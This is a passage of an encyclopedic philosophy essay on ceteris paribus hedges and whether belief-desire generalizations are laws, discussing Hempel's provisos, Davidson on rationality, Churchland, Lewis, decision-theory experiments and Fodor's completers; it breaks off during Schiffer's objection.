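# Ceteris paribus hedges and whether belief-desire generalizations are laws

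## What a belief-desire generalization says and why it needs a hedge

People explain and predict each other's actions by what they want and believe. A woman crosses the road because she wants bread and thinks the bakery is open, and a neighbour who knew both facts could have predicted it. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Many think it rests on generalizations connecting beliefs and desires with action, which are so familiar that people rarely state them. These generalizations plainly have exceptions, so philosophers who write them down add "other things being equal" or, in Latin, *ceteris paribus*. Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind and philosophers of science have argued over what this hedge adds and whether the hedged sentence should still be called a law.

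The generalization at the centre of the argument is short. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, has a person who wants that q, and who believes that doing a is the most efficient way to bring q about, attempting to do a. Here q is any state of affairs and a is any action. With the hedge written in, it becomes the belief-desire law:

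If a person wants q and believes that doing a is the best means to q, then, other things being equal, that person tries to do a.

In the stock example, Tom wants a beer, believes there is one in the refrigerator, and so goes there to get it. Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, gives this as the sort of generalization that philosophers of mind dispute. Strictly, Tom's case falls under the law only if he also believes that walking to the refrigerator is the best way of getting a beer, rather than, say, shouting for his flatmate. The example also ends with Tom going, while the law ends with a person trying. If someone has locked the kitchen door and Tom stands there rattling the handle, he has tried to reach the refrigerator but failed. The word "tries" therefore already allows for obstacles between an attempt and its success, before any hedge is added.

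The case of Tom and the beer is one instance of a general pattern. *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* treats a folk-psychological generalization as a schema in which the letters take different contents on different occasions, while "someone" ranges over all people.

### How the law fails

Tom may want the beer, know where it is, and still stay on the sofa. He may have promised his daughter not to drink tonight, and hate the thought of breaking the promise far more than he likes beer. He may believe, wrongly, that his bad knee will not carry him to the kitchen. The telephone may ring and make him forget, or he may have a stroke. These four cases follow the list in Rupert (2007), *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*: hated consequences, a belief that one is incapable, distraction, and a severe brain haemorrhage. Rupert ends the list with "or" and an ellipsis, and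 remarks that nobody can say precisely where it stops, which invites "other things being equal" as a catch-all.

In each case, the condition of the generalization holds but the predicted result does not follow, so each is a counterinstance. A psychologist can explain the first two in terms of belief and desire alone. Distraction is at least a psychological matter, even if attention is neither a belief nor a desire. But in the stroke case, explaining why Tom did not get up requires going beyond psychology and mentioning blood vessels.

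Philosophers have disagreed about which sort of failure the hedge excuses. Keil reports the view that hedges in psychology excuse only "same-level exceptions", such as an overriding desire, while hedges in physics have to exclude every possible interference. This can't be right for the belief-desire law, because if the hedge covered only rival mental states, Tom's stroke would refute the law, and nobody thinks it does. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of belief-desire laws, held instead that exceptions to the generalizations of a special science (any science other than fundamental physics) are typically inexplicable in that science's own terms, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes. "Typically" seems too strong for Tom, since common-sense psychology could explain most of his failures. But Fodor needs only some failures to be inexplicable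 in psychological terms, as the stroke is.

The difference matters because one could in principle write the psychological failures into the law. One could add that the person believes she can do a, has no stronger desire against it, and keeps her mind on the matter. The law would be longer and clumsier but still psychological. However many conditions of this kind one added, they would not exclude the stroke. Donald Davidson used this point to divide the sciences, holding that only physics can keep improving its generalizations in the vocabulary it started with.

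### What philosophers ask of a law

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of science took it for granted until the second half of the twentieth century that laws are true, logically contingent, universal statements that support counterfactual claims. Their model was Newton's second law. A true statement is logically contingent if it could have been false. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true and universal, but it could not have been false, so it is not a law. On the classical empiricist view that Keil sets out, a universal statement also cannot name particular objects, places or times. "Whenever Tom wants a beer he fetches one" would therefore not be a law even if it were always true.

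Counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been otherwise, distinguish laws from statements that merely happen to be true. *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange 1993) uses the familiar examples that all gold cubes are smaller than one cubic mile and that all cubes of uranium-235 are too. Both statements are presumably true, but scientists treat the first as an accident and the second as expressing a law, because enough gold would have made a bigger cube, whereas enough uranium would have exploded.

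Laws support counterfactuals and ground explanations, and scientists project them from observed instances to new ones. Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, lists these three roles but warns that accidental truths can also play each of them, as the roles are usually stated. For example, suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires would still have been copper, but the law that copper conducts electricity would not have held. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, considers the related worry that support for counterfactuals and confirmation by instances are only symptoms of being a law and do not tell us what a law is.

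The belief-desire law has the symptoms of a law, which is enough for now. It supports the claim that if Tom had believed the beer was in the cellar, he would have gone down there. His wanting a beer explains why he got up, and we expect the same of people we have never met. The law is not universal, but other generalizations that scientists use to explain things also have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with Snell's law of refraction, Mendel's law of segregation and the statement that lack of vitamin C causes scurvy.

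One response is that hedged generalizations are not laws and that the sciences that depend on them do not really explain anything. Another is that the generalizations are not laws, but explanation never required universal laws. A third is that they are still laws because of what they share with Newton's laws, but anyone who holds this view must also explain the hedge.

### Why anyone minds

Intentional realists hold that beliefs and desires exist, have content and cause behaviour. Eliminativists hold that there are no such states. Both sides can start from the premise that folk psychology is a theory that postulates beliefs and desires. Churchland (1981), an eliminativist, gave this premise a classic statement in *Eliminative Materialism*. He argued that explanations of behaviour presuppose laws, at least "rough and ready ones", that predictions and counterfactuals about behaviour presuppose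 them too, and that folk psychology is the shared body of lore that contains these laws.

Realists such as Fodor argue that because we predict one another extremely well using belief-desire generalizations, the generalizations are probably close to the truth and the states they mention are probably real. This argument requires the generalizations to have content. Fodor insisted that the hedged generalizations are neither false nor uninformative, but admitted that explaining how they can be both hedged and informative would be a long story.

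An eliminativist benefits whether belief-desire generalizations are false or empty. If they are false, the theory is in trouble, and we may come to reject its postulates as chemists rejected phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning bodies gave off. If they are empty, the argument from success fails, because a sentence compatible with everything is not confirmed when Tom gets up. The hedge also would not save a theory whose subject matter does not exist. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, observes that we cannot attribute the failures of phlogiston theory to disturbing factors, since there was never any phlogiston to disturb.

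But the eliminativist's conclusion depends on the shared premise that explanation requires laws. Someone who rejects that premise can give up the belief-desire law and still believe that Tom wants a beer. Losing the law would remove one important argument for intentional realism, but it wouldn't show that intentional realism is false.

### Kinds of hedge

"What other things, and equal to what?" Hempel asks of the phrase "ceteris paribus". There are at least two answers, which correspond to what Gerhard Schurz, followed here by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls comparative and exclusive hedges. A comparative hedge requires the factors that the law does not mention to stay the same from one state of a system to another. For example, heating a gas increases its volume if, among other things, the pressure stays constant. An exclusive hedge requires interfering factors to be absent.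 Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but even a steady pull from a massive neighbour would distort the ellipse. Nancy Cartwright suggested that "other things being right" would be a better translation for hedges of this sort.

The belief-desire law has an exclusive hedge, which requires interfering factors to be absent. Holding them constant is not enough, since a Tom with the same brain damage on Monday and Tuesday stays on the sofa both nights. A different generalization, which does compare two states of Tom, is that the more he wants a beer, the likelier he is to get up. Experimenters can test claims of that kind by assigning people to groups at random, which evens out the factors nobody has listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also classes the belief-desire law as exclusive, but describes its hedge as requiring the absence of factors that cause irrational behaviour.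 That is too narrow, because Tom can also stay on the sofa rationally, to keep his promise or because he thinks he cannot walk.

Exclusive hedges can be divided further. A definite hedge specifies what it excludes, so it can be replaced by a strict law, one that holds without exception under the conditions it states. If A is the condition of the original law, B its result and C the absence of the specified interferers, the strict law is "everything that is A and C is B". The planetary case comes close to this, since its hedge excludes any appreciable force on the planet except the attraction of the sun. Hempel points out that for a double star such a condition can be stated in the terms of Newtonian mechanics, by requiring the total force on each body to equal the gravitational force from the other, though anyone applying the theory still has to assume that they have counted all the forces.

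An indefinite hedge excludes all interfering factors without listing them. The usual example is that birds can fly. Exceptions include penguins, birds with broken wings and birds covered in oil, and the list has no obvious end. Strevens (2012) notes in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers have thought it plausible that an exact statement of a hedged regularity would have to be infinitely long.

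The hedge on the belief-desire law is of this indefinite sort. Its interferers include strokes, sedatives and falling ceilings. A psychologist could name nothing these have in common except that they stop people from trying to get what they want. If we replace the list with a requirement that Tom's brain work normally, and "normally" means "in such a way that wanting leads to trying", we have only restated the hedge.

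Hempel thought that writing "usually" would not avoid these problems. The theory of magnetism does not include how often a draught or a stray magnetic field will disturb a hanging magnet, because such things are outside its scope. He thought the same about sentences linking psychological states to behaviour. A theory of desire, for example, does not cover how often the telephone rings. His objection seems right about precise probabilities, but less obviously right about a loose "normally", which later philosophers have tried to defend.

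### The dilemma

Lange's 1993 paper illustrates the difficulty with a metal bar. Heating a bar of length L₀ by ΔT changes its length by ΔL = k·L₀·ΔT, where k is a constant for that metal. As stated, this is false, because somebody might be hammering the bar inward at one end. Adding "unless somebody is hammering it" doesn't fix the problem, because a rigid casing on four of the bar's six sides would also upset the equation, and some hammering wouldn't, since a gentle tap on a frictionless surface just moves the bar along. One ends up writing "in the absence of other relevant factors", but on the view Lange attributes to Hempel, this hedge leaves the statement specifying no relation between the quantities and is no better than saying that the equation "holds when it holds".

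Without the hedge, the belief-desire law is a universal statement, so a single counterexample refutes it, such as Tom having a stroke before he can act. With the hedge, it seems to mean that people who want q and believe a is the best means to q try to do a, unless they don't. That would make it vacuous, because the hedge would excuse every failure.

Lange says that Hempel never explicitly presents the problem as a dilemma, though Lange thinks the dilemma stands behind the discussion. Hempel's provisos are assumptions that nothing else is at work in a particular application of a theory. "Nothing is interfering with Tom tonight" is an assumption of this kind. It is an ordinary claim, and it is false if the telephone rings. Astronomers made good use of such assumptions when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. Hempel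 would not allow a general policy of blaming failed predictions on unspecified interference, since that would leave a theory with no predictive or explanatory force. An indefinite hedge built into the law itself seems to permit this policy. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, maintain that nobody has given an acceptable account of how hedged laws escape triviality. They think that the laws of fundamental physics carry no such hedges.

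The second horn follows only if any failure at all counts as interference, since otherwise "unless something interferes" doesn't reduce to "unless they don't". Lange's 2002 paper disputes this assumption with an example from chemistry. Compounds contain their elements in fixed proportions by mass, except for those that are like ruby, in which chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, or like certain long-chain molecules, whose length varies, "or something like that". The list is open-ended, yet a chemist who meets DNA, which is neither quite like ruby nor strictly a polymer, can give good reasons for counting it as an exception, since its length varies and some of its subunits can stand in for others. Lange's point is that people can justify calling a factor disturbing without first finding out whether the predicted result occurred. He contrasts this with a runner, Jones, who claims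 that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, apart from muddy tracks, leg injuries and the like. Jones's hedge becomes meaningless when he fails on a good track in good health and pleads that it was the third Sunday in March.

The belief-desire law does fairly well by this test in familiar cases, since we can know about Tom's promise or his stroke before we check whether he got up. It is less clear how the test applies to interferers that nobody has thought of yet, which an indefinite hedge is also supposed to cover. Lange answers that people work out such cases as they arise, as they do in any science. Others have wanted a firmer guarantee, such as that every failure has a further condition behind it or an independent explanation.

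Critics who call hedged laws vacuous often also call them analytic, or true by virtue of what their words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stating the second horn, concludes that a hedged law is analytic from the worry that it lacks empirical content. In a sense this is right, since "they will unless they don't" is true by virtue of the meaning of "unless" and "not". But a hedge that works this way would make any sentence true, including "People who want a beer sing hymns, unless something interferes". The analyticity that bothers philosophers of mind comes from the words "want", "believe" and "try". Perhaps part of what we mean by wanting a beer is being disposed to try to get one. If so, the belief-desire law would not be an empirical discovery even if its hedge were perfectly definite, but the meaning of "want" would not make the sentence about hymns true.

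The two charges also correspond to different ways of protecting the law from an apparent counterexample. Tom is on the sofa, has said that he wants a beer, and has not moved. Someone who relies on a vacuous hedge grants that he wants the beer and insists that something unspecified interfered, while someone who treats the law as analytic concludes that he cannot have wanted it very much. Answering the first charge requires independent evidence of the interference. Answering the second requires independent evidence of the desire, which even a complete theory of interference need not provide.

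## Whether the generalization is true by definition

If Tom tells his flatmate that he wants a beer and then stays on the sofa all evening with nothing to stop him getting one, most people would conclude that he didn't really want one rather than count him as an exception to the belief-desire law. If people always respond this way, no behaviour can count against the law, and it may only spell out what "want" and "believe" mean.

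Followers of Wittgenstein such as A. I. Melden and Elizabeth Anscombe based an argument on this habit. Carvalho (1993), in *Paul M. Churchland*, presents it under its usual name, the logical-connection argument. Hume held that a cause and its effect are only contingently connected, so one could conceivably occur without the other. But when a person fails to act as predicted, we say we were wrong about her desire or belief, and when she does act, we treat the action as our criterion for attributing them. The connection therefore seems to be one of meaning. If it is, reasons do not cause actions, and no empirical law links the two.

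The argument fails for causes. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of its wording, but something did cause the fire. Davidson explains in *Mental Events* that causation relates events however we describe them, while laws are linguistic and apply to events only under particular descriptions. Tom's desire can therefore cause him to get up even if the meaning of "want" guarantees some link with getting up.

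Whether the generalization is a law remains in question, because a sentence that is true by definition is not a law, and successful predictions could not confirm it. One could reply that the meanings of "belief", "desire" and "action" are not linked at all. *Functional Explanations* (2014) describes this reply as initially attractive but seriously problematic. It is hard to say what wanting a beer would be if it didn't tend to make anyone fetch one.

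### The circle of evidence

When Tom makes no attempt to get the beer, someone who can find no interference can still keep the law by revising the desire or the belief she attributed to him. She can say that Tom was only making conversation, or that he suspects his flatmate of having drunk the last bottle.

The same freedom exists when Tom does get up, because we can infer a belief from an action only by assuming a desire, and a desire only by assuming a belief. His walk to the refrigerator shows that he believes there is beer in it only if we assume he wants beer. If he wants cheese, we learn nothing from the walk about whether he believes there is beer. Likewise, the walk shows that he wants beer only if we assume he believes the beer is there.

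Asking Tom does not avoid the circle, because his answer is evidence of what he believes only if he wants to tell the truth and understands the question. Davidson illustrates this with a purely behavioural definition, on which to believe that there is life on Mars is to produce the sound "Yes" on hearing "Is there life on Mars?" The definition works only if the person understands English, produces the sound intentionally and means it as an answer, and each of these added conditions is itself about the person's mind.

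Early experiments on gambling ran into the same difficulty. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that their subjects knew the odds and worked out how much they valued sums of money. Other experimenters used similar wagers, but assumed that value rises in proportion to money and worked out what odds the subjects believed in. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, noticed that one experiment could support either calculation. Suppose someone values a certain $4 exactly as much as a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads. She may think heads has a 50 per cent chance and value $4 half as much as $10, or she may value every dollar equally and think heads has a 40 per cent chance.

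The circle shows that nobody can test the law on one evening's evidence without settling what Tom wants and believes. It does not show that the law is a definition, because physicists can also choose what to revise when a prediction fails, as astronomers did with Uranus. Showing that the law is analytic would also require a reason why people should never give it up.

### Rationality as a condition of attribution

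Davidson offered such a reason. He starts from the claim that nobody has a belief by itself. To believe that there is a beer in the refrigerator, Tom has to have many other beliefs, for example that beer is a drink and that refrigerators have insides. A belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. An interpreter therefore has to attribute a set of attitudes to Tom together, and look for the set that makes the most sense of what he says and does.

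For Davidson, the set of attitudes that "makes most sense" of Tom is one on which he is mostly consistent, mostly right, and mostly after things worth having, by the interpreter's own standards. Interpretation requires this, because we can attribute a mistake about beer to Tom only if he has enough correct beliefs about beer for the mistake to concern beer at all. If no set of attitudes made him largely coherent, we would have no grounds for attributing any. So every agent to whom we can attribute beliefs and desires is largely rational, and nobody could have discovered the opposite.

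Davidson compares this with measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive, which means that if a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Suppose someone lays three rods side by side in pairs and finds a longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a. She could say that length is not transitive, but then it is unclear what assigning a number to a length would mean. She could also say that laying rods side by side is a bad test, or that the rods are not rigid. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to insist that one of these principles must be the definition and another the empirical fact, since together they help make up our idea of a rigid object.

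For the same reason, he would not call the rationality of agents analytic. He said he did not understand the claim, and described his own point as the sceptical one that we have no clear idea what would show that people do not choose rationally. He also concluded that no strict laws connect the vocabularies of psychology and physics.

This argument gives the analyticity charge only limited support, for two reasons. First, it requires only a large degree of rationality, so an interpreter can say that Tom wanted the beer on this night and irrationally did nothing about it, provided that he usually acts on his wants. It therefore doesn't establish the strict conditional that anyone with this desire and this belief will try. Second, it depends on a step from how we find out about beliefs to what beliefs are. Intentional realists, who think a belief is an inner cause of behaviour, can agree that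 interpreters have to assume rationality but deny that rationality is what makes a state a belief. Davidson's argument is much stronger against someone who thinks a belief is whatever the best interpretation attributes.

### Hempel's disposition

Hempel took the opposite view in *The Concept of Rationality and the Logic of Explanation by Reasons*. He held that calling an action rational partly means offering an empirical hypothesis about the reasons that motivated it. On his account, as Davidson reports it, rationality is a character trait that some people have and others lack, and that one person may have at some times and not at others. An explanation of why Tom got up would state his desire and his belief, add that he was a rational agent at the time, and say what a rational agent does in such a position. Hempel thought the assumption of rationality had empirical content because people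 often reason badly, overlook information or fail to act on their reasons.

Davidson replied that the trait cannot be both testable and necessary for explaining actions by reasons. We might test people's general rationality and use the results to help predict what they do. But people who did badly on the test would still act for reasons, often bad ones, so explanations by reasons cannot all depend on their having the trait. Alternatively, "rational" might mean that Tom was rational with respect to this desire and this belief at this moment. Every explanation does need something like that, but we seem able to check it only by seeing whether he acts. The supposed law would then be only part of what "rational" means here.

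This is a good answer to the idea of a general trait, but it is less clear that it supports the analyticity charge. Davidson accepts that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons. He objects that nobody can state, in a way that others could check, when people will act on their reasons and when they won't. Such a statement would spell out "other things being equal". If nobody can give one, the hedge is indefinite, as we already knew, and the objection becomes the charge of vacuity.

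### Churchland's empirical law

Paul Churchland, before he became known as an eliminativist, argued in *The Logical Character of Action-Explanations* (1970) that explanations of action rest on an empirical law. He collected the objections people raise when somebody claims that X did A in order to get G, such as that X didn't know A would work, or that X had an easier way. Each objection points to a condition that the explanation had taken for granted. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, sets out the six that resulted:

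1. X wanted G.
2. X believed that doing A was a way to get G in the circumstances.
3. X knew of no other way that X judged as good or better.
4. X had no other want that overrode the want for G.
5. X knew how to do A.
6. X was able to do A.

Churchland's law is that anyone who meets all six conditions does A. The sixth condition covers Tom's stroke without mentioning blood vessels.

The philosopher William Dray defended a rival view, that we explain an action by showing that it was reasonable, and need no law. According to Carvalho, Churchland objected that this leaves us unable to justify claims about what a person would have done with different beliefs or desires. Campbell reports another of Churchland's arguments, in which a man boils water because he wants coffee and so raises the water's vapour pressure, which he has never heard of. Wanting coffee doesn't make his action reasonable when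 it is described as raising the vapour pressure. Yet his desire helps explain why the pressure rose, and Churchland concluded that the explanatory force came from the law.

Churchland admitted that it is hard to imagine a counterinstance to his law. But it is also hard to describe an uncontroversial violation of the conservation of mass-energy, and giving up that principle would wreck the concepts of modern physics, yet physicists don't conclude that it is true by definition. He thought the two cases differed at most in degree. Carvalho connects this with Fodor and Charles Chihara's earlier point against Wittgenstein that a law can help fix what a theoretical term means and still get empirical support from the success of the theory it belongs to.

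The comparison shows that a principle can be very hard to give up without being a definition, but it is too favorable to the belief-desire law. When energy seemed to go missing in radioactive beta decay, Niels Bohr was willing to consider that it was not conserved. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried it away, and in 1956 experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino. Churchland's fourth condition needs similar independent support. If our only evidence that some other want overrode Tom's want for a beer is that he stayed on the sofa, we are assuming the other want just to save the law. Churchland also allowed that one could protect the law by adding "in the absence of deviating factors", which reintroduces the ceteris paribus hedge.

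### Lewis's definitions

David Lewis accepted that common-sense psychology defines its terms, and argued that it makes an empirical claim all the same. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about mental states, including those that connect belief and desire with action, and joining them into one long sentence, T. Next, replace "want", "believe" and the other mental terms with variables. The result, R, says that there are some states that cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the ways the platitudes describe. T is equivalent to two claims together:

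R, and if R then T.

The second claim is that if any states fill these roles, they are wanting, believing and so on. It only gives the meaning of the words. R is a claim about what goes on inside people, and it could be false. Lewis compared this to a detective who says that X, Y and Z planned a murder and describes what each did. The story defines "X", "Y" and "Z", but whether any three people did those things is a question of fact.

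In its simplest form, this reply concedes that no real case of wanting can break the belief-desire law, because a state counts as wanting only if it fills the role exactly, and the role includes obeying the law. We can learn from experience only whether anybody wants anything. But Lewis allowed that states could count as beliefs and desires if they made most of the platitudes about them true. The belief-desire law could then fail while enough of the other platitudes held, so it would not be analytic by itself, even though the platitudes together defined the terms. This looser version is more plausible, since we don't expect everything people commonly say about desire to be true. Neither version helps if the hedge is vacuous, because any state can fill a role that requires it to cause trying "unless it doesn't".

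### What fixed attributions predict

Tom's flatmate could save the law by changing her mind about his desires. She has less freedom if she has already learned what he wants from other choices, and has to use the same desires to predict the next one. Expected utility theory makes this precise. It replaces wanting with a number for how much a person values each outcome, called its utility, and replaces believing with a probability. The value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

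U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ...

A person's preferences have to satisfy certain axioms before anyone can assign such numbers. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers X to Y, she prefers a one-in-five chance of X to a one-in-five chance of Y, provided that what she gets otherwise is the same. The same holds for any other chance. A further, more technical axiom rules out infinitely large differences in value. The theory then predicts that she will choose an option with the highest U.

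Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how to measure degrees of belief and utilities without assuming either. Davidson illustrates the first step with two bets. One pays $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other pays a kick if it rains and $1,000 if it doesn't. If Tom prefers money to kicks and doesn't care which bet he has, he must think rain is as likely as not. We can then assign the kick a utility of 0 and the $1,000 a utility of 1. If Tom finds a crate of beer exactly as good as either bet, the crate has a utility of 0.5, and we can use further bets on rain to measure the utilities of other prizes. If he finds a prize with a utility of 0.9 exactly as good as a bet that pays $1,000 if there is beer in the refrigerator and a kick if there isn't, his degree of belief that there is beer in the refrigerator is 0.9.

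The theory now predicts that Tom, who has not yet chosen between the crate and the bet on the refrigerator, will take the bet. If he takes the crate, either the theory is wrong about him or his attitudes have changed.

Predictions of this kind do fail. Davidson describes an experiment in Jerusalem in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
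|---|---|---|
| I | A: a 1/2 chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | B: $400 for certain |
| II | C: a 1/10 chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | D: a 1/5 chance of $400, otherwise nothing |

Almost everyone chose B over A and C over D, including educated subjects. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing B over A means that u($400) is greater than ½u($1,000). Choosing C over D means that ⅒u($1,000) is greater than ⅕u($400), so u($400) is less than ½u($1,000). No utilities satisfy both inequalities. The choices violate independence, because C is a one-in-five chance of A, and D is a one-in-five chance of B. The French economist Maurice Allais had raised this kind of difficulty for the theory in 1953.

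Tversky himself pointed out a way to avoid even this contradiction. The calculation assumes that getting nothing is the same outcome in both choices, but getting nothing in A may be worse, because the person has passed up a certain $400. If we give that outcome a lower utility, the contradiction disappears. Tversky remarked that without some restriction on how we describe outcomes, we can always make choices fit the axioms. Davidson concluded that we could just as well assume the theory and take such experiments to test the experimenter's way of identifying preferences.

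But a psychologist can test the new description. If people hate to miss a certain gain, they should also hate it with other sums and in other experiments. An interpreter who invents a new desire after every failure can keep the axioms but predicts nothing. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different theory of choice and did not conclude that their subjects had no preferences about money. That would be strange if independence were part of what "prefer" means.

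Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith found something similar with transitivity. They asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeated this over several sessions, disguising the repetition and withholding payment until the end. At first some people preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. These cycles became rarer, and after six sessions they had almost disappeared. When the experimenters treated each person's most frequent choice in each pair as the real preference, they found almost no cycles from the start. Davidson thought this showed how readily we find a rational pattern in behaviour. Yet he also called the second result entirely unexpected, and the most frequent choices could have formed cycles too, however preference was defined.

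The experiment also showed how much such predictions depend on people's attitudes staying the same. Making choices was enough to change the subjects' later choices, even with no reward or feedback in between, and the meaning of "want" does not determine how long a want will last.

### What an analytic core leaves open

It may well be true by definition that nobody can act intentionally without some appropriate reason, as Davidson held. *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* mentions philosophers who find explanation by belief and desire already embedded in the everyday concept of action. But this doesn't establish the belief-desire law, under which having a reason leads to action, because everyone who acts could have a reason even if people hardly ever acted on the reasons they have. Davidson compared the number of actual adulteries with the number committed in the heart, and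 suspected that people do hardly ever act on their reasons.

The strong form of the charge is that no behaviour could count as evidence against the law. This is true of Tom's single evening on the sofa, but not of a long series of choices, unless the interpreter may change the desires and beliefs attributed to Tom at will. A weaker form survives, which is that a creature that did not generally try to get what it supposedly wanted would not want anything. This could be part of the meaning of "want", but we would still need experience to find out whether any creature meets the condition, how often such creatures fail to act on their wants, and why.

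The surviving core also affects where an explanation's empirical content lies. Davidson argues that when we explain Gerald Ford's compromise on an energy bill by his desire to please the voters, we learn a lot about what to expect from Ford and almost nothing about people in general. He compares this to explaining that a lump of sugar dissolved because it was soluble, from which we learn about that lump but not about other sugar. An intentional realist can accept this much, because Ford's desire would still be real and would still have caused his action. A realist who also wants a law about people in general has to find it in what the definition leaves open, including the exceptions.

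## Fodor's completers and Schiffer's objections

Davidson thought that nobody would find such a law, because describing the exceptions takes us outside psychology. He called a generalization homonomic if we can sharpen it by adding conditions in its own general vocabulary, and heteronomic if we can sharpen it "only by shifting to a different vocabulary" (quoted in Keil). The rule for how a heated metal bar expands is homonomic, since a physicist can exclude hammering by adding that no external stress acts on the bar, and stress is a physical notion. Earman and Roberts think physicists already assume this condition when they state the rule. The belief-desire law is heteronomic, because we cannot exclude Tom's stroke without talking about blood vessels.

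According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that homonomic generalizations require a comprehensive closed system, and that only physics provides one. Roughly, a theory is closed if it describes everything that affects the events it describes. Psychology isn't closed, since sedatives and falling ceilings affect what people do. Davidson concluded that there are no psychological laws, and his argument implies that biology and economics have none either.

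Robert Klee objected in 1992 that this standard would rule out purely physical laws, and that Davidson must be wrong because there clearly are some. Whether Klee is right depends on whether physics has strict laws. Cartwright holds that even the best candidates for exceptionless laws in physics fail. If so, physics fails Davidson's standard too, and the standard cannot separate it from psychology. If Earman and Roberts are right that fundamental physics has strict laws, the standard excludes psychology and most other sciences, but not fundamental physics.

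### Fodor on the special sciences

Fodor accepted that belief-desire generalizations are heteronomic but denied that this disqualifies them as laws, because every special science is in the same position. Earman and Roberts give biology and economics as examples. John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own, since any biological generalization good enough to be a law turns out to be largely a matter of physics or chemistry. Cartwright doubts that an economist could describe, in purely economic terms, the conditions that shield an economy well enough for its regularities to show. Earman and Roberts take this as a reason to expect no strict laws outside physics. Fodor would agree, but he thought a law did not have to be strict.

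Fodor's picture of these sciences dates from a 1974 paper. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, explains it with one of Fodor's examples, Gresham's law, by which bad money entering an economy leads people to hoard good money. The law is supposed to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large quantities of paper money entered the economy. Money can be metal, paper or a computer entry, and people can pay by writing a cheque or making a promise, so instances of money and payment have almost nothing in common physically. Reducing Gresham's law to physics would require principles linking "money" and "hoarding" to kinds that physics recognizes, and Fodor thought it implausible that such principles exist. But he also held that every coin and every payment consists of physical things obeying physical laws.

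The same goes for wanting a beer. Some pattern of activity in Tom's brain constitutes his want. The pattern may be different in his flatmate, and very different in a creature with another sort of nervous system. Philosophers call the physical state that constitutes a mental state on an occasion its realizer.

Fodor applied this picture to the hedge in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He said that psychology cannot eliminate its hedges using its own concepts, but that we have no reason to doubt that a lower-level science could, whether neurology, biochemistry or "at worst physics". The hedge would then stand for real conditions that some science could describe, even if psychology never will.

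### What a completer is

In 1991 the journal *Mind* published an exchange between Fodor and Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher who denied that there are any psychological laws. Fodor's contribution included a definition of the missing conditions, which he called completers. Let A be the mental state that a law mentions, B the result it predicts, and R a realizer of A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a condition C is a completer for R and B if and only if:

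1. R and C together are strictly sufficient for B.
2. R alone is not strictly sufficient for B.
3. C alone is not strictly sufficient for B.

"Strictly sufficient" means that, given the laws of the more basic science, B follows without exception. In Tom's case, A is wanting a beer and believing that walking to the refrigerator is the best way to get one, B is his trying to walk there, and R is whatever in his brain constitutes the want and the belief. The completer C would include a working blood supply to the brain, the physical facts that keep his attention on the beer, and the physical facts that amount to his having no stronger desire to stay where he is.

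The first clause requires that R and the completer together guarantee that Tom will try. The second explains why the law needs a hedge, since if R alone guaranteed that he would try, not even a stroke could stop him. (Taken literally, the clause means that a realizer sufficient on its own has no completer, which would count against the law when it ought to count in its favour. Earman and Roberts omit the clause from their statement of the definition.) The third ensures that the mental state contributes something. Suppose Tom also badly wants some cheese in the same refrigerator, and everything else is in place for him to go and get it. These conditions would guarantee that he tries to walk there even if he had no interest in beer, so they are not a completer for his wanting beer.

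With this definition, one can say when a hedged law is true. The simplest proposal, which Schiffer examined and Fodor came to think insufficient, is:

"Other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if and only if every realizer of A has a completer for B.

The proposal requires that some completing condition exist, but not that it hold on every occasion. When Tom has his stroke, the realizer of his want is present but the completer is not, so he doesn't get up. The law can still be true, because he would have tried to get up if he had had an intact blood supply and the rest of the completer. Because the completer only has to exist, nobody has to finish Rupert's open-ended list of interferers, and other sciences can find out what the completer is.

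Keil objects that requiring a completer to exist is quite different from specifying one, and that philosophers make no real progress until they specify it. This seems too harsh as an objection to a truth condition, because a claim that something exists can have content before anyone has found the thing. It is a better objection to anyone who hopes to use completers to test the belief-desire law, since no neurologist can currently write down a condition that, together with Tom's brain state, would guarantee that he gets up.

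### Realizers without completers

If wanting a beer is a functional state, defined by its typical causes and effects, then physically very different things can realize it. Schiffer objected that it is very unlikely that all these realizers have completers for every result that psychology predicts. One realizer might be structured so that nothing could make it produce B. On the simple proposal, that realizer would falsify the law even if all the others had completers.

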